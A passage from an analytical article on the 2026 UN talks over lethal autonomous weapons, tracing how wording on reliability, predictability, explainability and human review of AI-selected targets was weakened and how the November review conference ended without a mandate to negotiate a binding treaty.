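By the group's last session, which began on August 31, the draft included predictability and reliability, but states disagreed about them, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine, which uses AI-guided drones daily, wanted to keep both words and called the provision "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user would care about reliability. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others had asked what standard the words required. Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted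 to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom also wanted a system's outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

An error rate that is acceptable against missiles can be far too high in a town, so the question about the standard was fair. The added word "sufficiently" allows for this difference but doesn't specify who decides what is sufficient, or whether the operator learns what they decided.

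On September 3 the group's chair presented a revised draft. According to a second United Nations transcript, it asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations could be understood, because the chair considered understanding itself "difficult to ensure". The earlier wording required that somebody actually understand the weapon. Under the new wording, a state could comply by producing a thorough manual, even if operators never saw it.

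The next day, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to a Washington Post investigation reported by IANS. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. IANS also carried a similar account from Human Rights Watch, which added that references to explainability and traceability had been removed. The US and Russian governments did not respond to the Post, so their reasons for these deletions are not public. The chair had said earlier that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed parts of the law of war. That is a reasonable objection to vague terms, but it could also have been a reason to define them.

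The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Its definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Software such as Maven therefore seems to fall outside the definition when a person approves each target. But EJIL: Talk! argues that the definition is loose enough to include sensors and analysis software that feed an autonomous weapon. If so, states might have to review that software as part of the weapon. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

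The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the final night. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

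Experts have a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. A campaign group counted 98 states that favored a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

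The new mandate gives states another chance to define reliability and to require that operators receive test results, but under the consensus rule any one state can block that requirement. A voluntary text might be easier to agree on and could still include a template for a reliability sheet. An army could adopt the template by its own order, without sharing the figures with other states.
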